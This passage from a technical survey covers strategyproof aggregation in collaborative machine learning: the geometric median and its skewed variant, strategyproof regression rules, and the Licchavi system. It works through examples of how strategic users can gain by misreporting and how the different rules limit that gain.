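The coordinate-wise median depends on the choice of axes, and it can leave a whole budget unspent when every user wants to spend all of it. The geometric median avoids both problems. If the server rotates the axes, the outcome rotates with them. The outcome also lies in the convex hull of the reports, so the whole budget would be spent, with each project in the budget example getting a third. But the geometric median is not strategyproof, and for some arrangements of users the strategic gain has no upper limit.

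### One unit of force per user

The geometric median is the point z where the users' pulls towards their reports xₖ, each of one unit of force, cancel:

Σ (xₖ − z)/‖xₖ − z‖ = 0.

Three unit forces cancel only if each pair is 120 degrees apart. For reports at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), this happens at (1.27, 1.27).

If z coincides with one user's report, that user can resist a force of up to one unit from any direction. A report is therefore the geometric median when the other users' forces on it have a sum of length at most 1. For reports at (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), the first two users pull on the third report with a combined force of 0.89, so the median is (0, 1). If the reports do not all lie on one line, the geometric median is unique.

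El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this principle "one voter, one vote with a unit force". The geometric median satisfies it when force is measured by Euclidean length, and the coordinate-wise median satisfies it when force is measured by its largest component. Under the coordinate-wise median, each user pulls on every parameter separately with one unit of force, so the largest component is always 1, although the Euclidean length can be as large as √d for d parameters.

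### Why a minority cannot drag it far

A group of strategic users can move the geometric median only a limited distance if honest users outnumber them. Let T be the number of honest users and S the number of strategic ones. Let g be the geometric median of the honest reports alone, and let Δ be the distance from g to the furthest honest report.

Take a point z at a distance D from g, with D greater than Δ. All the honest reports lie in a ball of radius Δ around g, so seen from z they all lie within a narrow cone. Each honest user's force towards g is at least √(1 − Δ²/D²), and together they pull towards g with at least T times that amount. The strategic users can resist with at most S units. The forces can balance at z only if T√(1 − Δ²/D²) ≤ S, which means

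D ≤ Δ / √(1 − S²/T²).

If one of five users is strategic, the outcome stays within 1.03Δ of g. The limit rises to 1.34Δ if two of the five are strategic, and to 3.61Δ for 49 out of 100. It is loose when honest users disagree strongly, because Δ is then large. Users may also still gain by lying to move the outcome within this limit.

The geometric median is also no farther from the average than the reports' root-mean-square distance from the average. The same bound holds for the coordinate-wise median.

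These limits apply to a single aggregation. In the training that Cambus and colleagues study, the server aggregates gradients every round, and limited influence on each gradient does not guarantee limited influence on the final model. Hoang (2024) proves this in *The poison of dimensionality* for linear and logistic regression when the server takes the geometric median of the gradients from individual training examples.

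For linear regression, the attackers choose a target model, draw P random inputs and label them exactly as the target model would. At the target, all P examples have a gradient of zero, so they can hold the median at zero against a force of up to P units. Each of the H honest examples pulls with one unit of force, either in the direction of its own input or in the opposite direction. With many parameters, random directions are almost perpendicular, so the honest forces largely cancel. Hoang shows that their average has a length of at most about 12/√D, where D is now the number of parameters. If D is at least 169H²/P², the honest forces add up to less than P and training stops at the target.

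With one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, 1.69 million parameters are enough. The theorem assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, and at that size it requires about 150 billion honest examples, although a variant of the proof covers smaller datasets. The theorem shows that training would stay at the target once it arrived, but not that it would get there from an ordinary starting point.

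### What one liar can reach

For one strategic user, the achievable set consists of the points where the other users' forces add up to at most one unit. A user who reports such a point gets it, because their own force can balance the others' combined force. A user whose preferred model t lies in the set therefore does best by reporting t.

If t lies outside the set, an honest report produces a point on the set's edge, where the others' combined pull has size one and points directly away from t. This may not be the edge point closest to t, and if it isn't, the user can gain by lying.

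An example with three users shows the difference. One user reports (0, 0), another reports a point extremely far to the right, and the strategic user prefers (0, 4). Wherever the outcome falls, the distant user pulls it almost exactly to the right. The other two forces must then each point 120 degrees away from that pull, one up and to the left and the other down and to the left. The outcome therefore lies on a line that rises from (0, 0) at 60 degrees. This line is the upper edge of the achievable set, which is a wedge opening to the right.

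| Strategic user's report | Outcome | Distance from (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4), honest | (1.15, 2) | 2.31 |
| (0, 6) | (1.73, 3) | 2.00 |
| (0, 8) | (2.31, 4) | 2.31 |

The user's best lie is to report (0, 6), which moves the median to (1.73, 3), the point on the line closest to (0, 4). With an honest report, the user's pull meets the line at 60 degrees instead of 90, so the strategic gain is 1/sin 60° = 2√3/3, or about 1.15. The gain approaches this value as the distant user moves further away. Reporting (0, 8) moves the median too far and leaves the user no better off than an honest report.

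### When the achievable set is nearly flat

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the geometric median is not α-strategyproof for any α, so it doesn't guarantee that gains stay within a limit that might be tolerable, such as 15%. Their proof places equal numbers of users at four points, (−X, −1), (−X, 1), (X, −1) and (X, 1), where X is large, so the users disagree sharply on the first parameter and nearly agree on the second.

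If everyone else reports one of these points, their forces cancel at (0, 0). Near that point, the average force pushing z back is approximately Hz, where the matrix H describes how resistance grows as z moves. Moving z along the first axis barely changes the direction of anyone's pull, because the users are far away on both sides and already pull almost exactly along that axis. Moving z along the second axis turns all the forces back towards the centre, so the resistance is X² times as strong as along the first.

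With V other users, the achievable set is approximately the region where ‖Hz‖ ≤ 1/V. With two parameters, this region is an ellipse X² times as long as it is wide, and with more it is an ellipsoid. For X = 10 and V = 10,000, the ellipse extends about 0.10 from the centre along the first axis but only 0.001 along the second.

At a point g on the edge, two directions matter.

- If g is the outcome of an honest report, the user's preferred model lies in the direction Hg from g, because their pull must balance the others'.
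- If g is the closest achievable point to a user's preferred model, that model lies in the direction H²g, which is perpendicular to the edge.

The two directions are the same for a round set but can be almost perpendicular for a flat one. If g lies in the direction (X³, 1), then Hg points along (X, 1) and H²g along (1, X). With X = 10, Hg and H²g are 79 degrees apart. The honest pull is nearly parallel to the edge, so a short move along the edge brings the outcome much closer to the preferred model.

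For a preferred model very close to the edge, the strategic gain approaches (1 + X²)/(2X), which is 5.05 for X = 10 and grows without limit as X increases. El-Mhamdi and colleagues have the user choose a point slightly inside the set to ensure it is achievable despite the approximations. This guarantees a gain of only (1 + X²)/(8X), which also grows without limit.

Very few users could gain this much. In the example with 10,000 others, suppose an honest report at the worst point on the edge would leave the outcome 0.0001 from the user's preferred model. The best lie reduces this distance to about 0.00002, a strategic gain of 4.9. If an honest report would leave the outcome 0.001 away in the same direction, the gain falls to about 1.9. The two camps are 20 apart, so even the larger gain barely changes the outcome. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also expect strong incentives to be rare in practice,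 because the preferred model must be in a very precise position.

### A cycle of exaggeration

El-Mhamdi and colleagues worry more about the direction of the best lie. In the four-camp example, the user gains by reporting a point closer to the long axis, where most of the other reports are. In effect, the user plays down their view on the parameter that users nearly agree about and concentrates their force on the one that divides users.

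If many users do this, the reports become flatter than the users' true preferences. The achievable set then becomes flatter too, which strengthens the incentive to lie in the same way. El-Mhamdi and colleagues fear that users would escalate until the vote ignored every dimension except the most polarised one. In a vote on a moderation filter, a dispute about political insults could stop members' views on spam from counting, even though they might easily have agreed on it.

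This is a conjecture based on one user's best response, and the paper does not model how a whole population would adapt. Each user's gain shrinks as the number of users grows, so few people in a large population may bother to take the first step. The cycle seems more plausible where organised groups each control a substantial share of the reports.

### Many users from one distribution

No α holds in every case, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove the weaker asymptotic guarantee, which assumes that the other users' reports are independent draws from one distribution. Let L(z) be the expected distance from z to a random report, and let g∞ be the point that minimises it. The Hessian H∞ is the matrix of second derivatives of L at g∞, and it corresponds to H in the four-camp example.

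Their theorem is that the geometric median is asymptotically α-strategyproof with α equal to the skewness of H∞. Skewness measures how far a matrix can turn a vector:

skew(H) = max ‖x‖‖Hx‖/(xᵀHx) − 1, over all non-zero x.

The fraction is 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between x and Hx. If H stretches every direction equally, x and Hx point in the same direction and the skewness is 0. This is the case for a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, so in the limit of many users, nobody can gain noticeably by lying.

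The theorem requires three things of the distribution:

- It has a smooth density on an open convex region that contains all the reports.
- The expected length of a report is finite.
- There are at least five parameters.

The four camps violate the smoothness condition because their users sit on exactly four points. The proof needs the condition on the number of parameters, d, to rule out reports very close to the median, which make the forces change sharply. The chance that a random report lands within a small distance r of the median is proportional to rᵈ, so such reports are rarer when d is large. The proof also needs the expected value of 1/r⁴ to be finite, which requires d to be at least 5. El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not show that the theorem fails below five, and most machine-learning models have far more parameters.

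The proof uses nested balls around g∞. The example sizes below are for five parameters and a million other users, and they omit constants that depend on the distribution.

1. With high probability, no report lies within about 0.055 of g∞, so the forces vary smoothly there.
2. The geometric median of the other users' reports lies within about 0.0015 of g∞.
3. Within about 0.0023 of g∞, the Hessian for the actual users is close to H∞, and the third derivatives are not too large.
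4. One user can move the median by only about a millionth, so the whole achievable set lies in this well-behaved region. The limit on the third derivatives ensures that the set is convex, and the Hessian makes it approximately an ellipsoid.
5. Because the set is convex, it lies entirely on one side of the flat surface that touches it at the honest outcome. No lie can bring the outcome closer to t than that surface.

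The bound follows from comparing two distances to t. If an honest report leaves the outcome at a distance D from t, the surface is at a distance D cos φ from t, where φ is the angle between the honest pull and the perpendicular. H∞ maps one of these directions to the other, so cos φ is at least 1/(1 + skew(H∞)), up to an error that vanishes as the number of users grows.

The theorem does not give a practical number of users at which the guarantee starts to hold. That number depends on the distribution, the number of parameters and the level of certainty required.

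### Calculating skewness

The skewness of a matrix depends on its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. Let Λ be the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that

(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 ≤ skew(H) ≤ Λ − 1,

and that the lower bound is exact for two parameters.

Suppose H has eigenvalues 1 and 4. The vector that H turns most is (1, ½), which H maps to (1, 2). The product of their lengths is √1.25 × √5 = 2.5, and xᵀHx is 1 + 1 = 2, so the skewness is 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25. With eigenvalues 1 and 100, the vector is (1, 0.1), which H maps to (1, 10), and the skewness is 10.1/2 − 1 = 4.05.

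The lower bound is exact for any number of parameters. *Antieigenvalue Analysis, New Applications* (Gustafson, 2015) gives the smallest possible cosine between x and Hx as 2√Λ/(1 + Λ) for symmetric positive definite matrices of every size, and H∞ is such a matrix. *Matrix Versions of some Classical Inequalities* (Bourin) gives a short proof that shows why extra dimensions make no difference. The vectors x and Hx lie in a plane, where H acts like a two-dimensional matrix whose eigenvalue ratio is at most Λ. The two-dimensional formula increases with the ratio, so no plane can give a larger value than the formula gives for Λ.

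| Eigenvalue ratio Λ | Largest angle | Skewness | Upper bound Λ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 37° | 0.25 | 3 |
| 100 | 79° | 4.05 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 89° | 49.0 | 9,999 |

The guarantee is therefore much better than the upper bound implies. For large ratios, the skewness grows only as half the square root of Λ.

### A simulation with half a million voters

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested how the gain depends on the distribution by drawing 500,000 reports from a two-dimensional normal distribution. The variance was c along one axis and 1/c along the other, so the distribution was c times as wide along the first axis as along the second. They added 5,000 strategic voters who shared one target and together held about 1% of the voting power.

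To find a vulnerable target, the researchers looked for the most extreme median the strategic voters could produce along each axis and combined the two values. They then searched a grid of reports near this target for the best lie. The gain rose as the distribution became more stretched, but α stayed below 0.2 even with c around 40.

These gains are small because stretching a normal distribution has only a weak effect on the Hessian. For c = 40, the eigenvalue ratio of the Hessian is about 4.1, which gives a skewness of 0.26. The theorem does not strictly cover two parameters, but the formula helps explain the result. A normal distribution always has many users near the median, and they resist movement in every direction, whereas the four camps have nobody in the middle. With X = 10, the camps' reports are ten times as spread out along one axis as along the other, and the skewness is 4.05,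 compared with about 0.13 for a normal distribution stretched by the same factor. A population split into opposing camps therefore gives users much more reason to lie than one that varies more on some questions than on others.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from such tests. Finding the best attack on a rule is often computationally intractable, so researchers rely on heuristic searches. When a search finds no effective attack, one may still exist. The simulated gains are therefore lower bounds on what the strategic voters could achieve.

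### Users who care more about some parameters

A user with priority matrix S wants to minimise ‖S(z − t)‖ instead of the Euclidean distance. Rescaling space by S turns this into the Euclidean distance, and the ellipsoid argument then gives an asymptotic α equal to the skewness of S⁻¹H∞S⁻¹. El-Mhamdi and colleagues only sketch the proof, which relies on the same approximations as the main theorem.

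Suppose the first parameter is more polarised, so that H∞ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. The table shows α for users with different priorities.

| User's priorities | Diagonal of S⁻¹H∞S⁻¹ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Both parameters equally | 1, 4 | 0.25 |
| First parameter five times as much | 0.04, 4 | 4.05 |
| Second parameter twice as much | 1, 1 | 0 |

Users who care most about the polarised parameter have the most to gain from lying. This is a problem for content moderation, where the most divisive questions are often the ones people care about most. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider the ordinary geometric median unsuitable when most voters care strongly about a few highly polarised dimensions.

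"On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median" proposes the skewed geometric median as a remedy for strategic exaggeration. The server multiplies every report by a matrix M, takes the geometric median and multiplies the result by M⁻¹. If M halves the first parameter and leaves the second unchanged, a user pulls with half a unit of force along the first axis and a full unit along the second. A user who exaggerates on the polarised parameter then loses more of their influence over the other parameters.

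For a fixed M, the extended theorem holds with H∞ replaced by Hᴹ, the Hessian of the expected rescaled distance at the new median. To reduce α to zero, S⁻¹HᴹS⁻¹ must stretch all directions equally, so Hᴹ must be proportional to S². The paper's statement of the extended theorem has S^(1/2) instead, apparently by mistake, since the paper's example and a proof in its appendix both use S². For a user who cares four times as much about the first parameter, a Hessian equal to S^(1/2) would leave α at 0.59.

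Finding a suitable M is hard because changing M moves the median. Suppose three users report points at equal distances from (0, 0), 120 degrees apart, with one at (1, 0). Their geometric median is (0, 0). If M stretches the second axis by about 15%, the skewed median moves to (0.08, 0). The server then needs the Hessian at this new point, which may require a different M. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable matrix always exists, whether it is unique up to scale and how to compute it. They identify one easy case, in which each report differs from the median along only one principal direction of M.

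If the server estimated M from the reports, users could also influence the outcome through that estimate. The theorem does not cover this case because it treats M as fixed.

No skewed geometric median is asymptotically strategyproof for two users whose priority matrices are not proportional to each other, because Hᴹ cannot be proportional to the squares of both matrices. A server could look for the M that gives the smallest α across all its users, but nobody has yet determined what that M would be or how much protection it would offer.

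## Regression on labels that users choose

Regression fits a function that predicts a number, such as next week's demand for a coat, from known features of each case. In an older line of work on strategic users, each user holds one or more data points. The features are public, and users can lie only about the labels, the numbers that the function should predict. Users care only about the function's accuracy on their own points, not about its parameters.

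*Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) gives the example of the fashion chain Zara, which predicted each shop's demand partly from its manager's requests. Managers' salaries depended largely on their own shop's sales. They often asked for more than they needed when they suspected a popular item was running short.

A user with a single data point cares about only one number, the prediction at that point. Border and Jordan's dictatorship theorem for interacting parameters therefore doesn't apply to such users, and some practical rules are strategyproof.

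### Least squares and absolute error

Suppose five users have feature values from 0 to 4 and true labels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9, and the server fits a straight line. Least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, gives y = 2x − 1. The table shows each user's prediction and the label they could report to make that prediction equal their true label, if everyone else reported honestly. The last column shows each user's prediction if the server minimises the sum of absolute errors instead.

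| x | True label | Least-squares prediction | Best report under least squares | Absolute-error prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | −3.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 12.33 | 4 |

Under least squares, four of the five users gain by lying. When the last user raises their label by 1, their own prediction rises by 0.6. This amount, the user's leverage, depends only on the features. To raise the prediction from 7 to 9, the user adds 2/0.6 ≈ 3.33 to their label.

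Minimising absolute error gives y = x, which misses the last user's label by 5, but that user can't change the line by reporting a different label. Raising the label by 1 adds exactly 1 to the total error of every line that passes below it, so the ranking of these lines stays the same. Under squared error, raising the label from 9 to 10 adds 11 to the total for a line that predicts 4 but only 5 for a line that predicts 7, so the exaggeration favours the higher line.

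Dekel and colleagues prove that minimising absolute error is group strategyproof if each user holds one point and the class of allowed functions is convex. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions, as the class of straight lines does. If several functions tie for the lowest error, the server picks the one that is smallest under a fixed, strictly convex measure of size.

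The proof supposes that a coalition's lies change the fit from f to g without making any member worse off.

1. If each member had reported exactly what g predicts at their point, the server would still have chosen g, so the proof can assume that they did.
2. Let h be a mixture of f with a little of g. At each member's point, f and h are on the same side of both the true label and the false one. Switching to the false labels therefore changes the total error of f and h by the same amount.
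3. With true labels, f had no more error than h, so the same holds with false labels.
4. Total error is convex, so f also has no more error than g with false labels. The two functions tie, and the tie-breaking rule then makes them identical, so the lies changed nothing.

Other ways of measuring error usually lack this property. Dekel and colleagues show that under any convex loss that eventually grows faster than every linear function, some user has a reason to lie for some set of labels, unless the class has only one function or can fit every possible set of labels. Losses that grow more slowly can fail too. Suppose the server minimises the sum of the square roots of the errors and fits a constant to the labels 1, 2, 4 and 6. The fit is 2, but the user with label 6 can raise it to 4 by reporting 4.

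*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) extends the positive result. The server may give users different weights, provided the weights don't depend on the labels, and may add a convex penalty on the function, as machine-learning systems often do to prevent overfitting. But it must count errors above and below the line equally. Quantile regression, which weights the two sides differently, is strategyproof for constants but not for lines. In one example with 20 users, a user whose true label is 7.4 gains by reporting 2,000.

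A server could also keep using least squares and let users lie until they reach an equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their report. For labels between 0 and 1, Hossain and Shah prove in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (2020) that some strategyproof rule, given the true labels, produces the same fit as least squares does at equilibrium.

### Lines through medians

*Strategy-Proof Estimators for Simple Regression* (Perote and Perote-Peña, 2003) proposed a family of rules for regression with one feature, called clockwise repeated medians. The server chooses two groups of users by their features. For each user in the first group, it measures the clockwise angles of the lines to the users in the second group and takes the median angle. It then takes the median of these medians and draws the line through the two points that produced that angle.

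The family includes the resistant line, an established statistical method for limiting the influence of outliers. The line is chosen so that the median error is zero in both a left group and a right group of users. In the five-user example, let the left group be the user at 0 and the right group be the users at 2, 3 and 4. The line must pass through (0, 0), and its slope is the median of 1, 1 and 2.25, so the fit is again y = x.

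As with the one-parameter median, a user who lies can only move the resistant line further from their own true label.

*Strategic behavior in regressions* (Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz, 2012) tested whether people respond to this difference. In the experiment, 96 students in groups of eight played 48 rounds and earned more when the fitted line came closer to their true labels. The average lie was 2.79 under least squares and 1.32 under the resistant line. For comparison, the random part of the labels had a standard deviation of 2. Many students evidently didn't realize that honesty was their best choice under the resistant line, so a server can't assume that a strategyproof rule will produce honest data. Average earnings hardly differed, at 17.03 euros under least squares and 17.36 under the resistant line.

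Chen and colleagues found a mistake in the original theorem, which allowed any two groups that do not overlap, or a first group contained in the second. In their counterexample, the first group has points (1, 0), (3, 1) and (5, 1.9), and the second has (0, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 3). If everyone reports honestly, the fitted line is y = 1. The user at x = 4 can raise their prediction from 1 to 1.8 by reporting 1.8 instead of their true label, 3. The rules are group strategyproof if the two groups are identical, if a vertical line separates them, or if they do not overlap and one has a single member.

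The same paper extends the resistant line to any number of features. With d coefficients, including the intercept, the server uses the public features to sort users into d groups. It then finds the function that makes the median error, or the error at another chosen rank, zero in each group. Exactly one such function exists if the groups are well separated, meaning that however they are divided into two sets, a flat boundary in feature space can separate the sets. The result is related to the ham sandwich theorem, which states that a single flat cut can halve three objects in space.

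With two features, the server needs three groups that no single straight line can pass through, such as clusters at the corners of a triangle. Two different fitted planes give equal predictions along at most one straight line in feature space. That line misses at least one group, so one plane is higher than the other for everyone in that group.

Lying therefore fails for the same reason as under the one-parameter median. A coalition can raise the fit for a whole group only if some member whose true label is at or below the old fit reports a higher label, and the higher fit makes that member worse off.

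Such rules may leave many users without influence. Chen and colleagues do not know whether the server can always form well-separated groups that each contain a constant fraction of the users when there are two or more features.

They also show that under every strategyproof rule for users with one data point each, the prediction at a user's point is the median of the user's reported label and two limits set by the other users' labels. These limits are much like the ends of the achievable interval for the one-dimensional median. The rule must meet this condition for all users with a single linear function, which is difficult, and no explicit description of all the rules that do so is known.

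### The cost in squared error

In the five-user example, the sum of squared errors is 10 for least squares and 25 for the absolute-error line, a ratio of 2.5. Chen and colleagues proved that this ratio never exceeds the number of users, n, and that with four or more users, no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 for all features. These two bounds were far apart for large populations.

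Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) closed this gap in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, showing that the best possible guarantee for a model with d coefficients is d + 1. With a million users and ten coefficients, the upper bound falls from 1,000,000 to 11.

Their rule minimises absolute error weighted by the square root of each user's leverage. The weights depend only on public features, so the rule is still group strategyproof. In the example, users at the two ends get a weight of 0.77 and the one in the middle gets 0.45. The line becomes y = 2.25x, with a ratio of 2.19, within the guarantee of 3.

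To see where d + 1 comes from when the coefficients are unrestricted, let r* be the vector of least-squares errors and r the vector of errors under the new rule. The difference u = r − r* is perpendicular to r*, so

‖r‖² = ‖r*‖² + ‖u‖².

Let W be the weighted sum of absolute errors. Then

‖u‖ ≤ W(r) ≤ W(r*) ≤ √d · ‖r*‖.

The first inequality holds because an error of 1 for one user can add at most the square root of that user's leverage to the length of u. The second holds because the rule minimises W. The third holds because the leverages add up to d. Together they give ‖r‖² ≤ (d + 1)‖r*‖².

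Randomness can reduce the loss of accuracy further if users want to minimise their expected absolute error. Huang and colleagues draw about d/2 users at random, favouring sets whose features differ. Among the models that fit those users' labels exactly, the server chooses the one with the lowest squared error over all users. When the model is a single constant, this is the mix of the average and a random user's report that Chan and colleagues analysed.

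For a line, the server draws one user. The user at x = 4 has leverage 0.6 and a 0.3 chance of being drawn, in which case a lie of size 1 leaves them worse off by 1. If the server draws someone else, the lie can still help, but the user's remaining leverage contributes only 0.3 to the expected gain. The expected gain therefore never exceeds the expected loss. The guarantee is 1.5 for a line, 1.83 for ten coefficients and always below 2. No other rule that is strategyproof for such users has a better guarantee.

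If users want to minimise their expected squared error instead, no random rule can guarantee less than d + 1. For every other positive power of the error, some random rule improves on d + 1. To use these rules, a server has to know how much worse users find one large error than several small ones. The random rules also require unrestricted coefficients, whereas the deterministic rule works when the coefficients are restricted to any closed convex set.

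### Users who hold many points

Huang and colleagues still assume linear models, public features and one label per user. The one-label restriction matters because users with several points can gain by lying when the fit minimizes absolute error. Dekel and colleagues show this with two users and a constant function. The first user's true labels are 1, 1 and 0, and the second's are 0, 0 and 1. Every constant from 0 to 1 gives the same total error, and the tie-breaking rule selects 0, which leaves the first user with an error of 2. If that user reports 1, 1 and 1, the fit becomes 1 and their error on their true labels falls to 1.

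Dekel and colleagues remove this incentive with a rule called project-and-fit.

1. The server fits a function to each user's data separately.
2. It replaces the user's labels with that function's predictions.
3. It fits one function to all the relabelled data, again by absolute error.

In the example, the server itself changes the first user's labels to 1, 1 and 1 and the second's to 0, 0 and 0, so neither user needs to lie. The rule is group strategyproof when the server fits a constant or a line through the origin with one feature. Its total absolute error is at most three times the minimum, and no strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee a smaller multiple, even with two users. Suppose one user labels 100 points 0 and 99 points 1, while another labels all 199 of theirs 1. After relabelling, there are 199 labels of each kind. If the server breaks the tie by choosing 0, the total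 error on the original labels is 298, compared with 100 if it chooses 1.

Project-and-fit stops being strategyproof when the fitted line can have an intercept. Suppose one user holds (0, 0) and (4, 1), and another holds (1, 1) and (2, 0). The fit is y = x/4, with an average error of 0.625 for the second user. If that user reports (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), the fit becomes y = 1 and their average error falls to 0.5.

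A user with several points cares about a combination of coefficients, so the interactions in Border and Jordan's theorem arise again. Dekel and colleagues conjecture that for linear functions of two or more features, with at least three points per user, a strategyproof rule that can output every function must be a dictatorship. A dictatorship can be very inaccurate. In one of their examples, following either of two users gives an average error of 1/2, although another function has almost no error.

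Payments solve the problem for any loss function and any class of functions for which the server can find the best fit. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard payment scheme in economics, each user pays an amount equal to the other users' total error and may receive a sum that does not depend on their own report. The user's error plus the payment is then the group's total error, which the server already minimises if the user is honest. In the example with labels 1, 1 and 0, the first user's lie reduces their error from 2 to 1 but raises their payment from 1 to 2. Coalitions can still manipulate the payments, and Dekel and colleagues note that charging users online is often impractical. Other work, including *Truthful High Dimensional Sparse Linear Regression* (2024) by Zhu, Manseur and colleagues, uses payments to compensate users for lost privacy.

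These results carry over approximately to users who care about a distribution of cases, such as all the searches in their field. The server draws random cases from each user's distribution and collects that user's labels for them. If the class of functions is simple enough, the number of cases needed is proportional to log(1/δ)/ε². With probability at least 1 − δ for each user, every function's average error on the sample is then close to its average error over the distribution. If the rule is strategyproof on the sample, no user can then gain more than ε by lying.

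The server must choose the cases itself for this to work. *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces* (2020) points out that project-and-fit is not strategyproof if users can submit copies of their points, and that Chen and colleagues' rules based on separated groups fail if users can hide points. When five users prefer the constants 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, project-and-fit outputs the median, 3. If the user who prefers 7 submits their point five times, the output becomes 7.

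## Licchavi, which learns a global and a personal model

*Strategyproof Learning*, by Farhadkhani and colleagues, presents Licchavi, a system named after a clan in ancient India known for an early form of democracy. On a social network, it would learn one filter for the whole site and a personal filter for each member. The model can have any number of parameters. Licchavi lets users submit as many examples as they like and needs no payments, because it assumes that they judge the outcome by its Euclidean distance from their preferred model, whereas the regression rules assume that they judge it by its errors on their own points.

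### The loss

Licchavi chooses the global model ρ and the users' local models w₁, …, wₙ, which double as their personal models, to minimise

Σₖ Lₖ(wₖ) + λ Σₖ Σᵢ √(δₖ² + (wₖᵢ − ρᵢ)²), where δₖ = δ/√(1 + Iₖ).

The local losses Lₖ are the same as under the squared penalty, and only the penalty on differences between the local models and the global one changes. The new penalty is a pseudo-Huber function, summed over the parameters i. It behaves like a squared difference when the gap is much smaller than δₖ and like an absolute difference when the gap is much larger. Iₖ is the number of user k's answers, and the operator sets λ and δ.

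User k pulls the i-th parameter of the global model towards their local model with a force of

λ(wₖᵢ − ρᵢ)/√(δₖ² + (wₖᵢ − ρᵢ)²).

This force is always smaller than λ, however extreme the local model is. Submitting the same answers five times therefore cannot raise a user's force above λ, whereas under project-and-fit it could give one user control of the outcome.

Users with little data have a large δₖ, so they pull weakly unless the gap is wide. Farhadkhani and colleagues chose the formula for δₖ because statistical uncertainty also shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. A user's local model can also move, and it settles where the data and the penalty pull on it equally hard. Users can therefore pull on the global model only as hard as their data pull on their local model.

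The table shows the effect for the five users who prefer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, with δ = 10. For simplicity, each local model is fixed at its user's preferred value.

| Answers from each user | δₖ | Pull at a gap of 1, as a share of λ | Global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.20 | 3.30 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.71 | 3.04 |
| 9,999 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

When users give few answers, the global model is close to the average of 3.4, and when they give many, it is the median. Users who give more answers also have more influence. If the user who prefers 7 gives a very large number of honest answers while the others give three each, the global model rises to 3.88.

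Licchavi's loss has exactly one minimum if every local loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Licchavi therefore needs no tie-breaking rule, unlike the ordinary median with an even number of users.

### A lie that pays

Without further assumptions, Licchavi is not α-strategyproof for any α, whether the strategic user targets the global model or someone's personal model. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this with three users, two parameters and λ = 1. Two honest users have the same local loss,

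(A²/2)(A·w₁ − w₂)² + w₂/2 + (w₁² + w₂²)/(2A²),

where A is a large number and w₁ and w₂ are now the two parameters of one local model. The first term keeps their local models almost exactly on the steep line w₂ = A·w₁, and the global model stays within 1/A² of them in each parameter. The second term makes each of them pull downwards along w₂ with a force of ½.

The strategic user prefers (0, 1). An honest report pulls w₂ upwards with a force of 1, which cancels the honest users' combined downward force. The pull on w₁ then determines where on the line the model settles. Since the honest report has w₁ = 0, the model settles at about (0, 0), a distance of 1 from the user's preferred point.

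If the user reports (1/A, 1) instead, the report pulls w₁ to the right, which moves the model up the line to about (1/A, 1). The user loses 1/A on the first parameter but gains 1 on the second. With A = 100, the distance falls from about 1 to about 0.01, a strategic gain of roughly 100. The published proof uses looser estimates and guarantees a gain of only 1 + A/140, but this bound also grows without limit as A increases.

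The example is sensitive to the honest users' combined downward force. If that force were 0.9 or 1.1, this user would do about equally well with either report when A = 100, but someone with a different preferred model might gain instead.

### From a dataset to an interval

Licchavi becomes strategyproof for the global model under two conditions. The local losses must be gradient-PAC*, which ensures that enough honest answers reveal a user's preferred model, and they must split by coordinate:

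Lₖ(w) = Lₖ₁(w₁) + … + Lₖd(w_d),

where d is the number of parameters. The proof by Farhadkhani and colleagues reduces a choice among all possible datasets to a choice of one number per parameter.

1. **Remove the other local models.** For any global model ρ, each other user's best local model is determined, so their data and penalty together become a function of ρ alone. This function is convex, and its slope along each parameter never exceeds λ.
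2. **Replace data with a model.** The penalty pulls on a user's local model with a force of at most λ√d, whatever the other users submit, so enough data outweighs it. Data attacks and model attacks are therefore equivalent, as they are under the squared penalty.
3. **Replace the penalty with an absolute value.** The pseudo-Huber penalty exceeds the absolute difference by at most δₖ per parameter, and δₖ shrinks to zero as the answers accumulate.
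4. **Separate the parameters.** If the strategic user submits the model s, each parameter of the global model now minimises f(ρᵢ) + |ρᵢ − sᵢ|, where f is strictly convex and represents everyone else, divided by λ.
5. **Find the achievable set.** The user can hold ρᵢ at any value where the slope of f is between −1 and 1. Because the slope of f only increases, these values form an interval, and the outcome is the point in it nearest to sᵢ.

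An honest report therefore gives the closest achievable outcome, as it does under the coordinate-wise median. The second step also protects honest users, because an attacker who submits more data cannot increase the number of answers those users need.

The published proof has a gap for attacks on personal models. It treats the target's penalty as an absolute value too, which is accurate only if the target has given many answers. Suppose there are two users, λ = 1, and the target has a local loss of w²/2 and δₖ = 1. This could arise from three answers with δ = 2 in a one-parameter regression. The strategic user has plenty of data and wants the target's personal model to equal 1. Since the target's pull is always below 1, the global model follows the strategic user's report.

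| Strategic user's report | Global model | Target's personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | 1 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.90 |

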